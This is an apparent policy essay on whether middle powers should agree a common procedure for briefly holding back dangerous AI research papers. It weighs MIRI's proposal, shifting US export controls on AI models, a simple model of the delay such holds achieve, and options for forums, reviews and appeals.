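Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and the damage outside AI negligible. The damage within AI could be considerable, particularly to education. A professor who taught a prohibited method would be breaking the rules, and doctoral students would have to choose topics the Research Controls division allowed.

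Safety research could also suffer, although the halt is meant to give it time, potentially decades. Some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more capable. The division would have to decide whether to allow the next such method, and a cautious official might refuse.

Governments could also abuse the monitoring. Scher warns that they might use it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower protection much less risky than most of the other methods. Scher and colleagues respond that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their argument is persuasive to people who think superintelligence is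 close, but people who doubt this would have to accept definite surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

Although several countries are meant to share control, at first only the United States and China would have it, and China is an authoritarian state. A Chinese scientist who had emigrated to the Netherlands might have to answer questions from Chinese officials about past research, and might reasonably be frightened even with a Dutch official in the room. Middle powers could ask for inspectors from third countries to conduct such interviews, but under the draft both the United States and China would have to agree.

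## How middle powers could set a common publication policy

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would at first decide which AI research to allow. Middle powers could instead agree on their own policy for the few results they consider too dangerous to publish immediately, and invite larger allies to join. In 2026, several people and institutions urged middle powers to cooperate on AI, but mostly on computing power, safety standards and trade.

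### What the 2026 proposals cover

In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together so that the great powers could not dictate to them one at a time. He mentioned AI only briefly and did not discuss publication. In June, policy advisers and researchers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the meeting but, under its rules, leaves most speakers unnamed. Participants wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies that was independent of the United States and China. One adviser complained that little had followed from the Davos speech, and said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development now, "nothing would happen", because Canada had too little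 to bargain with. The article reports no proposal about publishing research.

In September, Brookings proposed that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and that their governments commit to buying each other's systems for hospitals, power grids and railways. Members would keep open-weight models as a fallback in case a foreign government cut off access to closed ones, so the plan depends on someone continuing to publish weights.

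The most ambitious plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), from Oxford. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU about 5 per cent. It proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computing power, bring leading researchers home and train frontier models together. Its main steps deal with building the models rather than with who may see the results.

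CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus have been cited as precedents for a joint AI model. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, while Airbus keeps its designs to itself. Partners would have to choose between these approaches before they started training the model. Otherwise, a government that had promised the weights to its universities might not pay for a model that the other partners later decided to keep secret.

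### How American controls affect allies

American policy on AI models changed repeatedly between January 2025 and late 2026, and allies had little say in it. The first attempt to control weights was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, because officials feared such models would help non-experts develop weapons and would support cyberattacks. Companies headquartered in certain allied and partner countries could receive the weights without a licence, according to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

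The US AI diffusion rule did not control model weights that were freely available to the public (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). It also did not control closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). Each larger open release, from any country, would therefore have narrowed the rule's scope. But the rule covered some weights produced outside the United States, so an allied laboratory might have needed American permission to export its own model.

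Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as unenforced.

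President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which AI developers show the government models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government's help. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

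Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order applied equally to the other G7 members, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy. Britain's AI Security Institute was among those who had spent thousands of hours probing one model's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance". When the department eased the order on 26 June, Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

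The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce relied partly on a power to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. In three earlier opinions, the Bureau had told companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress from both parties asked what legal authority and criteria the department was using (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

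Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He also described the controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). If other American agencies had no formal chance to comment, allied embassies had none either.

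The government finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that month that the framework would leave out cheaper open models. It was still secret on 13 October, and outsiders could not tell, among other things, whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The answer determines whether Britain's institute can keep testing American models before release.

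Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but the main evidence comes from OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the government approved. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six American developers had also signed commitments on independent audits and internal controls by the end of September.

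These measures affect which models a Canadian or Dutch researcher can work with, and they can change suddenly, but none of them stops that researcher from publishing a paper. A middle power that copied American policy would have rewritten its rules several times in two years, and it could not copy the current framework because it has no access to the text.

### What one state gains by acting alone

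A state that holds back its own researchers' work can delay only the results they find first, and the delay ends when somebody elsewhere publishes the same thing. Suppose, as in Commey's model of withheld AI models, that others find a result at a constant rate. Let *s* be the share of dangerous results that come from the states holding them back, *r* the yearly rate at which someone in the world would publish the same result independently, and *T* the length of the hold in years. Only researchers outside those states can publish, so the rate falls to *r*(1 − *s*). Averaged over all dangerous results worldwide:

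*delay in years = s × (1 − e^(−r(1−s)T)) ÷ (r(1−s))*

The table assumes a one-year hold and a rate of two a year, so someone would publish the same result after six months on average. The shares are illustrative round numbers. South Korean figures cited by Brookings provide a rough check on the smallest share. They count eight notable AI models from South Korea in 2025, against 94 from the United States and China together, and few middle powers produce as many as South Korea.

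| Who holds results back | Share of dangerous results | Chance that a held result stays unpublished all year | Average delay for a held result | Average delay over all dangerous results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One middle power | 3% | 14% | 161 days | 5 days |
| A coalition of middle powers | 20% | 20% | 182 days | 36 days |
| The coalition and the United States | 45% | 33% | 221 days | 100 days |

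One state acting alone therefore delays dangerous results by an average of five days, and its own researchers bear the whole burden. The coalition delays them about seven times as long, but it also holds back about seven times as many papers. Each of those papers stays unpublished only three weeks longer than if its government had acted alone. Cooperation therefore multiplies the benefit and the burden by similar amounts, so a restriction that isn't worthwhile in one country will seldom become worthwhile because nine others adopt it.

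A coalition has other advantages that the formula leaves out. A company can't avoid the coalition's rules by moving a project from Toronto to London. Small countries can share reviewers, who are scarce in any specialised field. Members can also tell each other what they know about foreign research, which would help them judge whether an adversary could get a result elsewhere. That question was the biggest difficulty with the Corson panel's criteria in 1982.

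A coalition helps less when others would struggle to repeat a discovery. If rediscovery would take four years on average, a single state has a 78 per cent chance of keeping the discovery out of print for the whole year, and a coalition raises that only to 82 per cent. So a government whose researchers find a practical attack on widely used encryption shouldn't wait for its allies to agree before asking for a delay in publication.

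The formula counts only publication, so the hold would protect less than the table suggests if a foreign intelligence service found the same result and kept it secret. A leak about the hold may also speed up rediscovery, as Gidney thought Google's announcement of its secret circuits had done.

### What Canada, Britain and the EU already check

Middle powers have adopted many research-security policies since 2021, but most of them concern research partners and funding. Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in force since May 2024, denies federal grants to projects that aim to advance a listed technology, such as AI, if a researcher on the grant is affiliated with or funded by a foreign institution that Canada has listed as a security risk. Researchers denied a grant under the policy can still do the work with other funding and publish it.

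Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block deals that transfer sensitive technology, including a university's designs and techniques. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a company in Beijing. The sensor's designers had already published papers about it, which the Act did not restrict. The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team also advises universities on foreign partnerships.

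The Council of the European Union adopted a recommendation on research security in May 2024, asking governments, funders and universities to assess the risks of international projects, whatever the partner's country, and to set up advice services. The Netherlands had already opened a national contact point for such questions in 2022. The recommendation isn't binding, and its principle that research should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary leaves institutions with the difficult decision of what to restrict.

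These rules can lead to different decisions on the same project. A Canadian funder might have to reject a joint proposal because one member of the team works part-time at a listed Chinese university, while the Dutch partner's funder could approve it after an assessment. None of the three systems gives researchers a clear procedure for deciding when to publish a dangerous finding. In the EU, export control law partly fills this gap, but it worked badly in the bird flu case.

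### Where governments could agree

Several existing forums could host an agreement on publication, but none combines the right members with secrecy and legal force.

| Forum | Members | Handling of secrets | Power to bind members | Research-security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Only through members' own channels | None; it makes political commitments | Common principles in 2022 and best practices in 2023 |
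| OECD | About 40 mostly rich states | Limited | Some, but it mostly issues recommendations | A 2022 report and a collection of national policies |
| EU | 27 states | Has its own rules for classified information | Strong on trade, weak on national security | The 2024 recommendation |
| Five Eyes | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Excellent | No public treaty covers research | Joint security advice for technology companies |
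| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore | Mostly through each institute's own agreements | None | Joint testing of AI models |
| UN | 193 states, including China and Russia | Poor | Only through the Security Council, where five states have vetoes | A scientific panel on AI, but no publication rules |

The G7 is the best place to start because its members have already agreed on research-security principles and meet every year. It excludes Australia and South Korea, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU, so all three would have to join separately. The OECD could later collect statistics on how many papers each country held back and for how long. The UN could help with principles on safety research that everybody wants to share, but members could hardly discuss a secret weakness there.

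AI safety institutes have people who can judge whether a result is dangerous. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the intergovernmental Seoul Statement describes the role of such institutes as research, testing and guidance. LawAI also finds that the remit of Germany's new institute is unsettled and that its founding decision refers mainly to cybersecurity. Institutes could therefore advise on a paper, but a ministry or funder would have to make the decision.

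The Five Eyes alliance can share secrets among its members, but it excludes most of the countries concerned. Britain learned of the encryption weaknesses through secret channels of this kind in 2026 and could not explain them to its own companies. A coalition that included Japan and the Netherlands would need new agreements on sharing classified information, or would have to keep its notices vague enough to share without them.

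States could adopt matching national rules, as several did for quantum computers, instead of creating an organisation. This would also avoid giving the United States a membership to object to. According to Brookings, the US State Department has drafted a letter to partner countries about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The draft warns that members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it. The main target was a new Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power body.

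Deciding whether to invite the United States is harder. Participants in Ottawa wanted an authority separate from the United States. At the G7 summit in France that same week, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that it could lead one. A strong argument for American participation is that it would nearly triple the average delay in the table. But if Washington could veto the group's decisions, the common policy would in effect be American policy. The group could exchange notices with the United States while each government kept control over its own researchers' papers.

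### A procedure for the few dangerous papers

The bird flu and hacking-software cases suggest preparing the procedure before anybody needs it. A workable version for university and publicly funded research might look like this:

1. The authors ask a national office whether their paper falls into one of the agreed risk categories. If it does not, they can publish immediately.
2. If it does, the office sends the other members a one-page summary without the method. It asks whether anyone has already published the result and whether they have a reason to delay it.
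3. A panel in the authors' country, including specialists in the subject, decides within 14 days. If it misses the deadline, the authors can publish.
4. The panel can hold particular passages, code or weights for up to 90 days. During that time, vetted people who can repair the problem or check the result get the full version.
5. The panel can extend the hold once, for another 90 days, if two other members agree. After that the authors publish, unless their government classifies the work under its ordinary law.
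6. The authors can appeal at any stage to people who had no part in the decision.

The British advice team and the Dutch contact point already answer questions from researchers, so they could become the national offices if they hired more technical staff. Companies could join voluntarily. A coalition can't compel an American laboratory to take part, but it could ask companies that want early access to its experts to give the same notice in return.

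#### Keeping the categories narrow

The amount of harmless research the procedure catches depends on the risk categories. Suppose a country's researchers write 10,000 AI papers a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and that reviewers flag 90 per cent of the dangerous papers and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If they review everything, they will hold nine dangerous papers and about 200 harmless ones. If the categories first narrow the pool to 200 papers that include all 10 dangerous ones, reviewers will still hold nine dangerous papers but only about four harmless ones.

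The policy could reasonably cover working attacks on infrastructure that its owners can't quickly repair, and methods or weights that give non-experts substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons. It should exclude general improvements in training AI models, since others rediscover many of them quickly and students need them most. MIRI's researchers would object that these improvements are the most dangerous results. Anyone who shares their view of superintelligence would also find a 90-day hold far too weak, but a voluntary coalition without the two leading powers could not impose the ban they want.

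Categories can also become obsolete, so each one should lapse after a year unless the members renew it. Members should be able to drop a category earlier if a model that anyone can download already provides the same help.

#### Sharing a notice without breaking the law

Existing export laws could prevent members from sharing the details of a dangerous paper with each other. The notice should contain nothing controlled, but the full version sent to vetted readers might need a licence. The EU has a general licence for sending many controlled items to countries including Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, but it doesn't cover South Korea. An Australian team that agreed to a 90-day hold could lose its exemption for fundamental research. Australia would need to exempt holds under the common procedure, and every member would need a standing licence for sending full versions to vetted readers.

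Readers should qualify for access through their institution and their role in the project, and members should consider nationality only where their own law requires it. Once one member has vetted a hospital's security team or a cryptography group, the others should accept that vetting. Otherwise defenders would spend the hold period applying for access in ten countries.

With every notice, more people also learn that a dangerous result exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of a similar danger under the American framework, where government systems would hold sensitive details of many companies' models and become a target. Leaving the full paper with the authors' institution, and sending the notice to civilian safety institutes before intelligence agencies, would reduce the danger and give defenders a better chance of learning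 about a weakness before a spy agency decided to exploit it.

#### Recognising each other's reviews

A paper with authors in Toronto, Delft and Melbourne should need only one review. The lead institution's country could conduct it, and the others would accept the result. Authors might then choose a lead institution in the most lenient country. To limit this, any member could ask the panel to reconsider within the first 14 days, but no member could stop publication alone. American secrecy orders in the 1940s were easier to impose than to lift early. Ending a hold unless there is agreement to continue it corrects that bias.

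Limiting holds to a short period sacrifices less security than it might appear to. At the coalition's assumed rate of rediscovery, a three-month hold delays publication of a result by an average of 75 days, or about 82 per cent of the hold's length. A one-year hold delays it by 182 days, or half the hold's length. The later months burden authors and readers as much as the earlier ones but add less delay, because somebody else has often published the result by then.

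A period of 180 days may be too short for results that others can't easily find, especially when a country needs years to replace the affected systems. The procedure lets governments classify such work, but they would then have to follow the formal rules and accept responsibility for the decision, as President Reagan's 1985 directive intended.

#### Appeals and teaching

The Dutch courts never settled whether Fouchier's bird flu paper needed a licence, because he already had one. A new law should let researchers challenge the decision to hold a paper even after they have published it. Only then could courts settle what a category covers before the next dispute. Authors should also get written reasons. Where secrecy prevents this, someone with clearance should be able to argue the authors' case before the appeal body.

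Teaching needs explicit protection because the 2017 corrections to the hacking-software control helped researchers who reported flaws but made no specific provision for closed courses. Lecturers should be free to teach anything already published, including techniques that resemble the held result. Students who helped make a discovery should keep access to it whatever their nationality. If the hold covers part of a doctoral thesis, approved examiners could read the complete version so that the student graduates on time, and the public version could follow when the hold ends. Japan compensates inventors for losses under its patent secrecy law, and governments could pay for an extra term when a hold delays a student's next project.

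The group should publish yearly counts of papers reviewed, held and released on appeal, and the average length of a hold. The Corson panel wanted such a record in 1982. Without one, the group could not tell whether its reviewers were becoming more cautious each year, a tendency that officials in the Second World War admitted to having.

### Safety research to share with everyone

Some safety research is more useful if rivals also have it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examines when countries such as the United States and China could work on such research together. It considers three dangers: that the work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

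Verification methods let one party check another's claims about its AI, for instance that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size. Both sides have to trust the method, so keeping it secret would defeat the purpose. Protocols, such as a common procedure for reporting accidents, work better when more laboratories follow them. Neither usually requires revealing how to build a more capable model.

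Members could list work of this kind for immediate release without review. Other safety research would need more care. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain questions and answers that an attacker wants, but researchers could publish the scores and the design and share the questions only with vetted laboratories. Research on evading a safety monitor could also help attackers, but developers in many countries, including China, need it to strengthen their monitors.

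The three dangers matter less between allies than between rivals, so a middle-power group could share more internally than Bucknall and colleagues would recommend for the United States and China. The group should be cautious about labelling work as safety research just to get it onto the list. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback would have qualified if judged by its purpose, but not if judged by its effect on capabilities.

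### The case for staying open

A middle power could reject a common policy, publish everything its law allows and lobby its allies to do the same. Its researchers would avoid the review, and it could try to recruit scientists whose own governments had become more restrictive. After 2016, students with Chinese names who avoided American universities went to other English-speaking countries in larger numbers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California long ago, so it counts researchers these countries might attract back as well as those they already have.

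R Street makes the commercial argument that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models helped Chinese developers and taught customers that Washington could switch off American AI. Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model on 13 June 2026, one day into the shutdown. R Street gives no sales or usage figures to show how many customers moved. It also reports that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built a system that coordinates several models to work around restrictions like the shutdown, and said the system matched Mythos and Fable. If Sakana can do that with models it is free to use, Japan's government has a good reason to oppose restrictions on those models.

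The calculation for a country acting alone also supports the open strategy. If one middle power's restrictions would delay dangerous results by only five days on average, its refusal to restrict them does little harm. If that country left the coalition in the table and published everything, the coalition's share would fall from 20 to 17 per cent and the average delay from 36 days to 30. The rest of the group could tolerate one such departure, but not several at once.

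Even if most of a country's papers are harmless, a rare one could describe something dangerous that nobody else would soon have written about, such as a practical attack on water systems. An entirely open country would have no prepared way to warn the people who could defend against it. An open policy also carries diplomatic risks. Brookings lists ways Washington could press middle powers that acted independently, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. Allies might also stop sharing secret warnings with a government that they expected to allow all research to be published.

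Opposing American restrictions is worthwhile but hard to do alone, as Britain found in June. Europe, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory chips that American companies need, so together they have some leverage. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these products, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. They could instead ask the United States for something specific, such as advance notice and a named official to hear objections whenever it restricts a model that allies use.

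The open strategy and the common procedure both lead to immediate publication for nearly all papers. They differ on perhaps a few dozen papers a year across the whole group. A country that objects to holding any paper could still take part in the notices and hear about weaknesses that affect its own hospitals and banks. It would only have to promise to keep the information confidential until publication.
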